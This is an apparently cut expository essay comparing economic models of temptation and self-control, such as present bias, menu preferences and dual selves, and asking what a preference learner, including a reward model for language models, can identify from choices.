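At the table, the kale is worth 1 − 2.5 = −1.5 to A, so A eats the donut, which is worth −1. The kale is worth 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 to B, so B eats the kale. Ordering in advance involves no temptation, so both order kale. With the donut gone, lunch is worth 1 to both. Removing the donut is therefore worth 2 to A, who gets a better lunch, and 1.5 to B, who gets the same lunch without the struggle.

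A's payment does little to distinguish this model from present bias. With present bias, A would pay at most 1 rather than 2, but only because A pays today for a benefit tomorrow. If A could pay after lunch, the limit would also be 2. B's payment distinguishes the models much better, since B would pay up to 1.5 with control costs and nothing with present bias.

The two models also give different results for persuasion. With control costs, talking A into eating the kale while the donut is on the table does harm, as in Peysakhovich's model, lowering the value of lunch from −1 to −1.5. If A is present-biased and the assistant counts later costs in full, the same persuasion raises the value of lunch from −2 to 0.

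### One preference over menus

The economists Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, obtained the third model's behaviour from a single person whose preferences never change, although that model seems to need at least two parts, a planner and something that tempts it. In their example, someone prefers a vegetarian lunch in the morning but craves a hamburger by noon. They start from how this person ranks menus in the morning, before anything is tempting.

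Three of the assumptions about the ranking are standard. It is complete and transitive, it is continuous, and combining two menus with the same third menu in a lottery doesn't change which of the two is better. The fourth assumption, Set Betweenness, is new. If menu M is at least as good as menu N, then the menu that contains everything in both is no better than M and no worse than N. In the standard model, the combined menu is exactly as good as M, but Set Betweenness allows the extra options to make it worse.

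Gul and Pesendorfer prove that a ranking satisfies all four assumptions exactly when this formula represents it:

U(M) = max over x in M of [u(x) + v(x)] − max over y in M of v(y)

Here u is the value of an option when it is the only one available, and v measures how tempting it is. The person picks the option on the menu with the highest u + v. The cost of self-control is the difference in v between the most tempting option and the one they pick.

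To apply this to A and B, let u be 1 for the kale and −1 for the donut. Let v be 0 for the kale. For the donut, let v be 2.5 for A and 1.5 for B.

| Menu | Person A | Person B |
|---|---|---|
| Kale only | 1 | 1 |
| Kale and donut | 1.5 − 2.5 = −1 | 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 |
| Donut only | −1 | −1 |

These are the same values as in the planner model. For A, having both foods is as bad as having only the donut, because A will eat the donut either way. For B, having both is better than having only the donut but worse than having only the kale. Gul and Pesendorfer define self-control by B's pattern.

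A learner can use the formula to infer differences in u and v from what each person would give up. B would give up 2 units to have only kale instead of only a donut, which is the difference in u, and 1.5 to have only kale instead of both, which is the difference in v. A would give up 2 in both cases. This gives the difference in u, but the learner finds out only that A's temptation is at least 2, because any temptation that strong would produce the same amounts.

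A's order and A's lunch no longer contradict each other, because they are choices from different menus. *Self Control, Revealed Preference and Consumption Choice*, a later paper by Gul and Pesendorfer (2002), gives the example of someone who commits to never smoking, is unexpectedly offered a pack of cigarettes, and smokes. This shows that they prefer smoking when cigarettes are available, but they may still prefer not to be offered any.

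The formula also includes sophisticated present bias as an extreme case. As v is scaled up, the penalty for resisting temptation grows until the person always takes the most tempting option, and they rank menus expecting this. Gul and Pesendorfer show that for finite problems without uncertainty, a suitable choice of u and v exactly reproduces the behaviour of a sophisticated quasi-hyperbolic discounter.

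It cannot describe a naive A, however. If someone orders kale but eats the donut at the table, their v must strongly favour the donut, and the formula then implies that they would pay to have the donut removed. A naive A doesn't pay, because they don't expect to be tempted.

### The same numbers from two selves

In *Dynamic Inconsistency and Self-Control*, Bénabou and Pycia reinterpret Gul and Pesendorfer's single preference as two selves. They point out that Gul and Pesendorfer still need two rankings to describe the moment of choice, v for what the person is tempted to do and u + v for what they do. In their view, the model replaces the conflict between today's self and tomorrow's with a conflict within tomorrow's self.

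They model it as a contest. A doer cares only about v, and a planner cares about u + v. Each spends effort trying to get its way, and its chance of winning equals its share of the total effort. In B's case the doer gains 1.5 if B eats the donut. The planner values the kale at 1 and the donut at −1 + 1.5 = 0.5, so it gains only 0.5 if B eats the kale. In equilibrium the doer spends 0.28 and the planner 0.09, and the doer wins three times in four. Judged by u, the average lunch is worth

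0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × (−1) = −0.5

which is exactly the value that Gul and Pesendorfer's formula gives B's menu. The loss of 1.5 now comes entirely from the risk of eating the donut, since Bénabou and Pycia don't subtract the effort of the contest from the value of lunch. In A's case there is no contest, because the planner's u + v also favours the donut.

In the contest, unlike in the original formula, a cue such as the smell of baking can make the doer's effort more effective even though the menu is the same. If the cue doubles the doer's effectiveness, the odds of eating the donut rise from 3:1 to 6:1, and the value of B's lunch falls to −0.71. Putting the donut in a cupboard could have the opposite effect.

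Dekel and Lipman (2012), in *Costly Self-Control and Random Self-Indulgence*, give a third account, which involves no contest. The person never resists temptation but doesn't know in advance how strong it will be. They prove that any ranking of menus that fits Gul and Pesendorfer's formula also fits a model of this kind. In their construction, the person at the table maximises v + Ru, where R is a random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. B then values the kale at R and the donut at 1.5 − R, and eats the donut whenever R is below 0.75. The chance of giving in is again three in four, and B's menu is again worth −0.5.

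B's payment of 1.5 therefore fits a person who always resists and finds it unpleasant, a planner who loses most of its contests with a doer, and a succession of selves who give in on most days. A learner that saw only the payment could not distinguish between these accounts. Dekel and Lipman recommend also observing choices from menus. The chance that B eats the kale ten times in a row with the donut present is about one in a million under the second and third accounts, which have random lapses, assuming the lunches are independent.

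The number of selves is thus partly a matter of description. Fudenberg and Levine reach a similar conclusion starting from two selves, since the basic version of their dual-self model satisfies Gul and Pesendorfer's assumptions. They argue that these assumptions have to be relaxed to explain why people give in to temptation more often when their minds are busy. Observers can see whether a person resists or gives in, however many selves the model has.

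### Looking for person B

In 2002, Gul and Pesendorfer knew of no experimental evidence on whether people like B exist. Toussaert (2018), in *Eliciting temptation and self-control through menu choices*, designed an experiment to find them. For 45 minutes or more, 120 people at New York University watched a number that changed every second. Five times, without warning, they had to enter the last number they had seen, earning $2 for each correct answer. The temptation was a strange true story written by someone in the room. Reading it meant giving up the pay for one of the five answers.

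Before the task, participants ranked three menus: no access to the story, guaranteed access, and a free choice during the task. Half the time, a lottery gave them the free choice regardless of their ranking. Toussaert could therefore observe people who faced the choice without wanting it.

Forty-three people, or 36 percent, ranked the menus as B would, with no access first, the free choice second and certain access last. People had little reason to report indifference when ranking, so Toussaert also asked how much money or extra time they would give up to get a menu they had ranked higher. If we count only the preferences people would give up money or time for, 28 people, or 23 percent, fit B's pattern. Only three people, or 2.5 percent, fit the pattern of a sophisticated A, who expects to give in.

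The 43 people's predictions also matched their behavior. Only one predicted that a person with the same ranking would read the story. Of the 27 who faced the choice, one read it, compared with a quarter of the other participants who faced it. A model in which such people usually give in, as B does in Bénabou and Pycia's contest, would have predicted far more readers. A model with random lapses would fit these results only if the lapses were very rare.

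The payments also suggest that resisting has a cost. Among the 43, those who were interested in the story offered an average of 20 cents to have it removed, while those who were uninterested offered 7 cents. People who thought they might read it offered no more than those who were sure they wouldn't. But the group was small, and the average payment was close to the average earnings people could expect to lose by giving in. Fear of lapsing could therefore explain the typical amount, though apparently not which people paid more.

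Toussaert looked for the cost of self-control in people's performance. Of those without access to the story, 52 percent answered all five prompts correctly, compared with 32 percent of those who could choose to read it. The groups were not fully comparable, because people who wanted no access were more likely to be denied it. Adjusting for this left a difference of similar size, but it was only marginally significant.

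The setting probably favoured self-control. Everything happened within two hours, in a room with no other distractions, and it was obvious what people gave up by reading the story. Toussaert notes that a short delay gives people less chance to change their minds or misjudge themselves, so the shares of As and Bs could be quite different for food or cigarettes.

Gul and Pesendorfer's formula doesn't describe everyone either. Forty-one of the 120 ranked the free choice above both of the other menus and eight ranked it below both, patterns that Set Betweenness rules out. Someone who isn't sure what they will want may value flexibility, and someone who expects to feel guilty about giving in might prefer to have no choice, even if that means certain access. When Toussaert took payments into account, at least 30 people still violated Set Betweenness. A learner that assumed the formula for all of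 them would misread at least a quarter.

### The case against several selves

Gul and Pesendorfer's main objection to multiple-self models concerns welfare. If A is a series of present-biased selves, removing tomorrow's donut is worth 1 to today's self, but tomorrow's self loses a donut it values at 1. Removal is not clearly an improvement unless someone decides which self's view counts. If A instead has a single preference over menus, removal is worth 2 to A and no other self loses.

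Economists who use present-biased models often judge policies by the preferences of the earliest self. Gul and Pesendorfer object that this separates what is good for people from what they choose. They cite a calculation by Gruber and Kőszegi in which high cigarette taxes make smokers better off. Smokers might still vote against such a tax, because the self who benefits is a past one. Some economists have proposed counting a change as an improvement only if every self gains. That rule would block removing the donut even when A asks for it.

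Gul and Pesendorfer count a person as better off with a policy only if the person would choose it. This makes claims about welfare testable. If a model implies that smokers benefit from a tax and smokers reject the tax, the model is wrong. But the answer depends on when the person is asked, and the standard counts both answers as right. A would choose today to have tomorrow's donut removed. If the assistant instead waits until lunch to offer to take the donut away, A will refuse, because the donut is then in reach and u + v is 1.5 for the donut and 1 for the kale.

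They also doubt that a game between selves, with its several possible solutions, sensibly describes one person. Separate players can get stuck in a bad solution because they cannot coordinate, but a person's present and future selves are closely connected and could presumably agree to abandon it.

Kőszegi and Rabin, in *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis*, reply that choices between menus cannot show who would be better off without the temptation. Someone might be happier with no candy in the house but never ask for it to be removed, because that would mean admitting weakness. Someone else might keep the candy because they wrongly expect to ignore it. Both choose the larger menu, as does someone who isn't tempted by candy. In the present-bias example, the naive A makes the same mistake as the second person. Removing the donut would improve their lunch as much as a sophisticated A's,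 but they would never pay to have it removed.

This objection seems right, and it matters most for people who misjudge themselves. Kőszegi and Rabin suggest inferring mistakes from choices in which the person's preferences are obvious, such as bets for money. But a bet on one's own behaviour gives the person a reason to change it. Toussaert avoided this by having participants bet on someone else with the same ranking. A learner could use a similar question to find out whether A foresees the donut.

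### Where the models agree and where they conflict

The models can predict exactly the same consumption and still imply different ways to help a person. Gul and Pesendorfer illustrate this with pensions. Suppose someone divides 1 unit of wealth between now and later, with logarithmic utility and no interest. A model with a present bias of 0.5 predicts that they spend two thirds now. So does the equivalent temptation model, in which spending now is as tempting as it is pleasant (v = u for current spending).

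Suppose the government takes 0.2 units from each person and returns them later as a pension. Both people can still spend two thirds now, and both do. The present-biased person gains nothing, because their spending hasn't changed. The other person can spend at most 0.8 now, down from 1, which reduces their cost of self-control from 0.41 to 0.18. If private savings earned a little interest and the pension earned none, the present-biased person would lose from the scheme, while the other could still gain.

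People's savings offer some indirect evidence. In a simple market that Gul and Pesendorfer describe, people with present bias hold either assets they can sell at any time or assets they can't, but never both. People with self-control costs hold a mixture. In practice, households that have homes and retirement accounts usually have bank accounts too, which favours self-control costs. The evidence is weak, though, because people also keep money in the bank for emergencies, which neither model includes.

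The models also give different results when someone else removes the temptation at the last moment. If an assistant takes the donut off the table without asking, a present-biased A loses 1 from the point of view of the self sitting there, and B loses nothing. With control costs, A gains 2 and B gains 1.5, as long as the donut is gone before either has to resist it. In *An experiment on temptation and attitude towards paternalism*, Krawczyk and Woźny tested reactions to such restrictions with free lunches of turkey or a more tempting burger. Participants chose menus for one another and could reward the person who had chosen theirs. A sizeable minority gave high rewards for a restricted menu, and these were largely the same people who restricted their own future lunches. Krawczyk and Woźny take this as support for costly self-control, but they acknowledge that people can welcome restrictions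 for other reasons, such as a dislike of choosing.

New menus can also distinguish the models. Suppose we add a cream cake with u = −3 and v = 3 to the kale and the donut. B still eats the kale, but the value of lunch falls from −0.5 to 1 − 3 = −2. Under present bias, adding a cake that B would never eat doesn't change the value of lunch.

Choices at new delays distinguish the models less clearly. Peysakhovich's planner, whose two systems discount at different rates, can order a donut for tomorrow but kale for the day after. A quasi-hyperbolic discounter would never do this, but a fully hyperbolic one might. For example, if k = 2 and the donut brings a pleasure of 4 followed a day later by a harm of 6, the donut is worth 0.13 when ordered for tomorrow and −0.06 when ordered for the day after.

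The table gives the advice each model implies for an assistant that can take orders and remove food. The advice assumes that the assistant knows how strong the bias or temptation is, and that later costs count in full in the present-bias version.

| Situation | One preference with noise | Present bias | Control costs or temptation preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agreement** | | | |
| Nothing on the menu is tempting | Serve what the person usually picks | The same | The same |
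| The person makes every choice in advance | Order kale | Order kale | Order kale |
| **Conflict** | | | |
| A eats the donut at the table | Order more donuts | Take orders in advance, or persuade A to eat kale | Take orders in advance and keep donuts away, but don't persuade A while one is on the table |
| A pays to remove tomorrow's donut | Treat the payment as an error and leave the donut | Remove the donut | Remove the donut |
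| A naive A doesn't ask for removal | Leave the donut | Suggest removing it | No advice, since the model assumes that people foresee temptation |
| B resists the donut but pays to remove it | Leave the donut, unless B sometimes slips | Leave the donut, since B will eat kale anyway | Remove the donut to spare B the effort |
| A more tempting cake appears, which B won't eat | Ignore it | Ignore it | Keep it off the table |
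| Someone orders a donut for tomorrow but kale for the day after | Treat one order as an error | With a hyperbolic discount curve, take orders two days ahead; with a quasi-hyperbolic one, treat one order as an error | With two discount factors, take orders two days ahead |

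## What choice data can and cannot identify

The right advice for A and B depends on which model describes them, and watching them for longer may not reveal which one does. A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data of a given kind would reveal it, provided the assumed model is true. Some facts about people's preferences are identifiable from their choices, but a learner that assumes no model can infer nothing about what people want, however many choices it sees.

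### Any reward function fits any behaviour

This follows from a proof by Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. The proof assumes the learner has complete information about how the world works and what the person would do in every possible situation, so further observation would not help. The learner must split this behaviour into a reward function and a planner, which can be any rule. A split is compatible if the planner, applied to the reward function, produces exactly the person's behaviour.

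Every reward function belongs to some compatible split, because it can be paired with a planner that ignores it and always returns the observed behaviour. With that planner, A would order and eat the same lunches whether A loved kale, loved donuts or wanted to starve.

Armstrong and Mindermann describe three degenerate ways to split a person's behavior into a reward function and a decision rule. All three fit the behavior perfectly without explaining it. Person A, who orders kale in advance and eats the donut at the table, might want nothing and act by reflex. Or A might want to do exactly what A does. In that case A gets a reward of 1 for ordering kale, 1 for eating a donut within reach and 0 for everything else, and always takes the action with the highest immediate reward. Or A might have the opposite reward function and always take the action with the lowest immediate reward.

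A helper that cannot rule out any reward function risks doing serious harm. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier result by Everitt and colleagues that, whatever the helper does, its loss is at least half the largest possible loss under some reward function.

### Why simplicity does not pick the right split

When several explanations fit equally well, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

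Their argument has two steps. First, a short program can recover the person's behaviour from any compatible split by applying the planner to the reward function, so no compatible split can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. Second, adding a few instructions to a program for the behaviour turns it into a degenerate split, such as "return this behaviour, whatever the reward". For example, suppose the shortest program for A's behaviour is a million bits long and the extra instructions in each step take a hundred bits. Then no compatible split is shorter than 999,900 bits, and the shortest degenerate one is at most 1,000,100 bits long.

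Armstrong and Mindermann expect a split that people would find reasonable to be longer than the degenerate ones, because it has to specify how strong each bias is, and these details are messy. In one experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security number changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as irrational, so a split that matches one person's judgements contains information that the behaviour does not. This argument isn't a proof, but even if the reasonable split were as short as the degenerate ones, simplicity would still give no reason to choose it.

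Preferring simpler models does not even tell us whether A likes or dislikes what A chooses. Someone who wants to be healthy and plans fairly well behaves exactly like someone who wants to be ill and plans in exactly the opposite way. The second description is barely more complex, since it only adds one minus sign to the reward and another to the planning.

Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't solve the problem. The length of a program depends on the programming language, and in some languages the reasonable split would be a single symbol, but nobody could design such a language without already knowing which split is reasonable. Counting running time as well as length leaves the degenerate splits about as simple as before. Some people have suggested requiring the planner and the reward function to be equally complex, but a learner could meet that requirement with another degenerate split,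 in which A wants nothing in some situations and wants to do exactly what A does in the others.

### Two rewards and a switch

Allowing several selves gives the learner even more freedom. *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* (Armstrong, 2017) describes an agent with two buttons, and a third button, X, that only an outsider can press. The agent starts by pressing its first button and switches to the other each time someone presses X. This is the agent's complete program, but at least three plausible reward functions fit it. The agent may want to press the first button, with X overriding its wishes like coercive brain surgery. It may want to press the second, with X freeing it from an annoying social obligation. Or X may change which button it enjoys.

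A's lunch choices have the same structure if X is a donut coming within reach. The donut may override A's wish for kale, let A eat what A wanted all along, or switch A from one set of preferences to another.

A learner can convert a two-self account into a single-reward account by moving one of the selves into the planner. Suppose a person has a far-sighted self that wants kale, a short-sighted self that wants donuts, and a rule that puts the short-sighted self in control at the table. The learner can keep the reward for kale and treat the short-sighted self and the rule as a bias. It can also keep the reward for donuts and treat the far-sighted self as the bias. It can even add a third self with any preferences, as long as the rule never puts that self in control. Choices alone therefore do not determine how many selves a person has. This holds for any behaviour, not only for the formulas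 that make menu preferences and planner-doer models equivalent.

### Assumptions people make about each other

People infer each other's preferences all the time, and often agree about what they are. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what humans tend to want and how they tend to go wrong. They call these normative assumptions and argue that nobody could learn them from observation alone.

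Looking inside the decision process may help. In one of their examples, a poker player holds a full house that only four tens would beat. Her opponent, Bob, has been playing very confidently, but she calls instead of folding. If she wants money, she called because she judged from the cards that Bob probably doesn't have the tens. If she wants to flatter Bob by letting him win, she called because she judged from his confidence that he does. The two reward functions are exact opposites but lead to the same action. An observer who could read her decision procedure would see whether it used the cards or Bob's confidence, and could infer what she wanted. But the observer would have to know what each part of the procedure represented, which for a human means knowing what her brain activity represents.

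In a comment on Armstrong's post, Rohin Shah, who later led the attempt to learn planners from simulated behaviour, suggested two ways to recognise a bias. One is that people would gladly accept a well-designed change to themselves that removed it. The other is that the same bias appears in many situations where people want quite different things.

The present-biased version of A values the donut at −1 when ordering ahead but at 1 at the table. Suppose we apply the acceptance test by offering A a pill that removes this bias. If A is sophisticated, A expects to eat tomorrow's donut and accepts a pill that works from tomorrow. At the table, A would refuse a pill that works at once, because it would mean losing the donut. If A is naive, A expects to eat the kale tomorrow and sees no need for the pill. The test therefore detects the bias only if A already knows about it and gets the offer in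 advance.

The test can also mistake a preference for a bias. Someone who loves expensive wine might gladly take a pill that made cheap wine taste as good, but their love of expensive wine is not an error. Conversely, an overconfident person may want to keep their overconfidence because it makes them happy. Shah acknowledged that "well-designed" covers a lot of complexity, and that when people say one thing and do another, their behaviour may be the better guide to their values.

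A more basic problem is that taking the pill is itself a choice. The information available to Armstrong and Mindermann's learner already includes whether A would take it, and the degenerate splits fit that choice as well as they fit every other. Giving A's decision about the pill more authority than A's decision about the donut is a normative assumption. It seems reasonable, at least when A understands what the pill does, but the learner has to be given it.

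Shah's other suggestion, to prefer the planner that leads to the simplest reward functions on new tasks, is more useful for ruling out degenerate splits. If A eats donuts, skips the gym and spends money meant for a pension, a single present bias and an ordinary reward function for each task can explain all three. A learner that assumes A wants exactly what A does has to invent a new reward function for each task, and it cannot predict what A will do in a fourth.

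Shah thought this would leave only the sensible split and its mirror image, in which A wants the opposite and plans in reverse. To exclude the mirror image, he suggested assuming that people are closer to rational than to anti-rational on simple tasks. His later experiments needed a similar assumption when the learner had no known rewards. But the test does not distinguish a bias from a short-sighted self, because such a self would also affect choices at lunch, at the gym and on payday. Shah also found the problem less clear when the learner observes all of a person's behaviour at once, with no division into tasks, and he described his own ideas for that case as "very unsatisfying".

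### When the learner knows the planner

Even if the learner knows exactly how a person plans, it may be unable to work out what would be best for them. Skalse and Abate prove this for people who do not discount exponentially. They start from three types of such people, the naive type, the sophisticated type, and a resolute type, who decides at the start and never reconsiders.

In the gym example, the resolute person joins and, unlike the naive one, also exercises. After joining, the resolute person still uses the weights they had at the start, 1/2 for exercising (−16) and 1/3 for the later benefit (30), so exercising is worth −8 + 10 = 2, which is better than going home. With exponential discounting, all three types would do the same thing.

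Skalse and Abate add Boltzmann noise to each type's choices and ask what could be learned from unlimited observation. For naive people (Theorem 7) and sophisticated people (Theorem 6), the choices reveal only how much better one action is than another in each state. Two reward functions therefore produce the same behaviour exactly when their Q-values, calculated for that type of person, differ by an amount that depends only on the state.

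This gap is large enough to hide what the person wants from the gym. We can compare Skalse and Abate's gym member with an invented one who enjoys having a membership card, mildly dislikes exercise and gets no benefit from it. Both are naive, and both value going home at 0.

| | Original member | Card lover |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for joining | −1 | 1 |
| Reward for exercising | −16 | −1 |
| Reward from the later benefit | 30 | 0 |
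| Value of joining, as they see it at the desk | −1 − 8 + 10 = 1 | 1 |
| Value of exercising, as they see it after joining | −16 + 15 = −1 | −1 |
| Join and exercise, without discounting | 13 | 0 |
| Join and go home, without discounting | −1 | 1 |

With a noise parameter of 1, both people join 73 percent of the time and exercise 27 percent of the time once they have joined. A learner therefore cannot tell them apart from these choices, however many visits it observes. But a helper that counts later outcomes in full should get the original member to exercise and leave the card lover alone.

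Theorem 9 shows that this problem arises in nearly every environment, since the theorem requires only that the person's actions sometimes affect what happens next. For any reward function, there is another that produces the same behaviour but has a different best policy under exponential discounting with factor γ. The one exception is when γ equals the weight the person gives to the next step relative to the present, which is 1/2 in the gym.

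Theorem 8 covers that exception too, but only for some environments. Unless the person discounts exponentially over every delay that can occur, there are environments where the behaviour does not determine the best policy, whatever γ is. The gym is one of them. With γ = 1/2, the original member should stay away and the card lover should join. Both theorems also apply to resolute people, and to predicting what someone with the same rewards but a different discount function would do.

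The same ambiguity arises when an exponential discounter gets help from a system with a different γ, but the system can avoid it by adopting the person's γ. For a hyperbolic discounter, copying the person's discounting would also copy their inconsistency, so a system designed to plan consistently has to use a different discount function.

These theorems show that a misleading reward function exists, not that a learner would choose it. A learner that knew exercise improves health would reject the card lover's reward function as implausible. It could also look at a situation where someone offers the benefit without the exercise, which the original member would value at 30 and the card lover at 0. Skalse and Abate cite work by Cao and colleagues showing that, for exponential discounters, combining several environments can reduce the ambiguity. The ambiguity in Armstrong and Mindermann's result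 is harder to reduce, because their learner already knows the person's behaviour in every situation.

### When the learner's model is slightly wrong

In practice the learner's model of the planner will contain errors, and the harm depends on the error. Skalse and Abate find that a learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality with the wrong noise parameter gets the size of the rewards wrong but still ranks all policies correctly. If the learner needs only the best policy, the person can make errors in any pattern, as long as they choose every action sometimes and the best action most often. A learner that assumes perfect choice has no such tolerance for errors in its model.

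Some of this tolerance may disappear with two selves. If each self has its own noise level, a wrong noise parameter for one changes how large its rewards look compared with the other's, which matters if the helper wants to weigh the two against each other.

An error in the discount factor is much more serious. Skalse and Abate measure the distance between the true and inferred reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where a small distance guarantees that acting on the inferred function leaves the person only slightly worse off. If the learner's discount factor is wrong by any amount, the learner cannot guarantee a distance below 0.5.

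Even a tiny error in the discount factor can matter, as an example with invented numbers shows. Two people discount by 0.9 per step, and the learner uses 0.91. For the first person, exercising has a reward of −90.5 and a benefit of 100 one step later. For the second, it has a reward of −0.5 and no later benefit. Both value exercising at −0.5, so they behave identically. At 0.91, exercising is worth 0.5 to the first person and still −0.5 to the second. The data are the same for both people, so the learner must infer the same thing about both, even though only the first should exercise under the learner's discount factor.

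The result describes the worst case, which helps reconcile it with Chan and colleagues' simulations, where knowing the type of bias was often enough even if the learner assumed the wrong strength. The example works because two large rewards nearly cancel, which is plausible for someone facing temptation. In the gym, the member weighs −16 against 15.

The same limit applies when the learner is wrong about what actions lead to, which might happen if the person has false beliefs the learner doesn't know about. Skalse and Abate also prove that small errors in the observed behaviour can lead to large errors in the inferred reward. This result is less worrying because the proof relies on people who are almost indifferent to everything, and Skalse and Abate suggest it would be natural to rule such people out.

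### A deliberate preference hidden by an automatic one

A learner that makes stronger assumptions can identify much more. In Masatlioglu and Vu's model, system 2 makes the choice with probability λ and picks its highest-ranked option. Otherwise, system 1 picks at random, with probabilities proportional to fixed weights. They prove that choices from menus of two and three options determine λ, the weights and system 2's complete ranking.

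The result can be the opposite of what the choices suggest. In one of their examples, a person chooses between x, y and z with these frequencies:

| Menu | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| x and y | 2/5 | 3/5 | |
| x and z | 2/5 | | 3/5 |
| y and z | | 3/5 | 2/5 |
| x, y and z | 11/35 | 12/35 | 12/35 |

Although x is system 2's favourite, the person chooses it least often from every menu that contains it. A learner that ranks options by how often the person chooses them therefore puts x last, and so does a learner that assumes Boltzmann (logit) choice. With equally many choices from each menu, the best-fitting utilities put y about 0.40 and z about 0.22 above x.

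Masatlioglu and Vu find this by looking at how the odds between two options change when a third joins the menu. D(xy, z) is the odds of x against y when z is available, minus the odds when it is not. If system 1 made every choice, D would always be zero, because its weights are fixed. System 2 makes a share λ of the choices and always picks its favourite option on the menu. When a less preferred option is added, the favourite keeps that whole share and loses only some of system 1's choices, so its odds against the others improve. When the new option is system 2's favourite, it takes the whole share from the previous favourite.

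The frequencies in the table give

D(xy, z) = 11/12 − 2/3 = 1/4

D(yz, x) = 1 − 3/2 = −1/2

D(zx, y) = 12/11 − 3/2 = −9/22

Adding z raises the probability of choosing x relative to y, and adding y raises it relative to z, so x is system 2's favourite. Adding x lowers the probability of choosing y relative to z, so system 2 must have chosen y when x was unavailable. System 2 therefore ranks x first, y second and z last.

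The other quantities follow from this ranking. When all three options are available, only system 1 chooses y or z, and it chooses them equally often, so their weights are equal. When only y and z are available, system 1 picks each half the time and system 2 always picks y, so λ + (1 − λ)/2 = 3/5 and λ is 1/5. The choices between x and y then imply that y has three times the weight of x.

The model also makes a testable prediction. Suppose we add a fourth option that has the same weight as y and z and that system 2 ranks last. The person will then choose x 28 percent of the time and each of the others 24 percent, so x goes from the least popular option to the most popular. Logit cannot produce this change, because it keeps the options in the same order of popularity in every menu.

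For this test, the person would have to make about 400 choices from each of the four menus before all three changes in the odds were two standard errors from zero. Someone choosing lunch once a day would need more than four years to make that many choices, and their preferences might well change in that time.

Avoiding a model is not necessarily safer. The economists Apesteguia and Ballester proposed the swaps index, which picks the ranking that places the fewest available options above the chosen ones. Masatlioglu and Vu describe a hypothetical person whose system 2 ranks x, y and z in that order and controls 60 percent of choices. Because system 1 strongly favours z, the index yields the order x, z, y. The index also rates this person as slightly less rational than an otherwise identical one whose system 2 controls only 55 percent of choices.

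### What the recovered preference depends on

Masatlioglu and Vu's result does not contradict Armstrong and Mindermann's, because it assumes most of the planner in advance. One important assumption is that λ is the same for every menu. If λ can vary between menus, the frequencies in the table also fit someone whose system 2 ranks x last. For example, x and y could each have a weight of 11 and z a weight of 12, with system 2 ranking y first and z second. The frequencies are exactly the same if system 2 controls 3 percent of choices from the full menu, 16 percent from x and z, 20 percent from x and y, and 23 percent from y and z.

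λ may quite plausibly vary. One explanation of the Amsterdam snack choices was that system 2 controlled far more of the advance orders than of the choices made on the day. Masatlioglu and Vu also derive their model from a system 1 that minimises effort and a system 2 that intervenes to improve the result. In that version, λ is constant only if the improvement system 2 requires is proportional to how often system 1 misses the best option.

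Even if the learner recovers every parameter, it has to decide which ones represent what the person wants. If the formula describes faulty memory, the person wants x and guesses whenever they forget. If it describes someone who sometimes follows a recommendation, x is the recommender's favourite, and the weights, which rank x last, are better evidence of the person's own taste. Masatlioglu and Vu also offer a reading with two selves, one that always wants its favourite and one that prefers a mixture. The choices are identical in all three cases, but a helper should serve x in the first and avoid it in the second.

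### Habits and fresh choices

The order of a person's choices can provide information that their frequencies do not. *Dual Decision Processes* (Cerigioni, 2021) models a person who repeats an earlier choice in familiar situations and otherwise picks the best option according to a fixed preference. A situation is familiar if its similarity to an earlier one is above a threshold. The learner starts with a similarity measure, such as the number of options two menus share divided by the number that appear in either, and has to infer the threshold and the preference.

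In Cerigioni's example, the options are numbered from 1 to 10. The person first picks 3 from a menu of 3, 4, 5 and 6, then 3 from a menu of 1 to 6, and then 1 from a menu of 1, 3, 4 and 7. The last two choices conflict, because both menus contained 1 and 3. But the second menu has a similarity of 0.67 to the first, while the third has a similarity of at most 0.43 to either earlier menu. The person had never picked 1 before, so the third choice cannot have repeated an earlier one. The learner concludes that the person picked 3 automatically the second time, and that they prefer 1 to 3.

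The learner can then classify other choices by comparison. If a choice was conscious, so were choices in less familiar situations, and if a choice was automatic, so were choices in more familiar ones. In the full example, the method classifies all eight choices correctly and places the threshold between 0.5 and 0.6, where the true value is 0.55. But it recovers only part of the preference and can't determine whether the person prefers 2 or 3. The learner can also detect some failures of the model by checking whether the choices it classifies as conscious contradict each other.

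Cerigioni contrasts this model with those of Strotz, Gul and Pesendorfer, and Fudenberg and Levine, in which, he says, the selves have conflicting preferences. Here the automatic self has no preferences, so the learner can discard its choices without ignoring anyone's wishes. This works for habits, such as when A takes a donut only because A took one in the same canteen yesterday. But the method doesn't identify temptation. If the canteen puts out a pastry that A has never tried, and A gives in to temptation, the method treats the choice as conscious and infers that A prefers the pastry.

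The two methods also need different kinds of data. Masatlioglu and Vu's method requires many choices from the same menus, with enough variation to estimate how often the person picks each option. A person who behaved as Cerigioni describes would repeat their first choice whenever the same menu came up in the same setting, so four hundred such lunches would contain little more information about their preferences than the first.

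## Pairwise comparisons from a person with several priorities

Developers who train language models on human preferences mostly show people two replies to the same prompt and ask which is better, rather than observing what people do. These comparisons involve no immediate temptation, so present bias matters less, but a person can still judge by different standards on different days.

People sometimes change their preference when they see the same pair of replies twice. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants preferred the same reply in both sessions in 68 percent of 75 comparisons. The rate was 74 percent when they had first called one reply much better and 59 percent when they had called it slightly better, but the sample is small enough that this difference could be due to chance.

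### A single score with noise

The usual way to learn from such comparisons is the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each reply a score r, and the probability that a person prefers reply a to reply b is

P(a over b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(a) − r(b)]))

This is Boltzmann rationality for two options, with the noise parameter absorbed into the scale of the scores. A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a reply and outputs a score. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded comparisons as probable as possible, and developers then train the language model to write replies that score highly. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), maximizing the probability of the comparisons is the most common objective for reward models, and pairwise comparisons remain popular partly because they are simple. People only have to say which reply is better, not by how much.

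Under the model, if someone prefers x to y with odds of 2 to 1, and y to z with odds of 3 to 1, they must prefer x to z with odds of 6 to 1. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) proves that one set of scores fits a person's choices exactly only if the odds are consistent in this way around every cycle of comparisons.

### Two standards and one score

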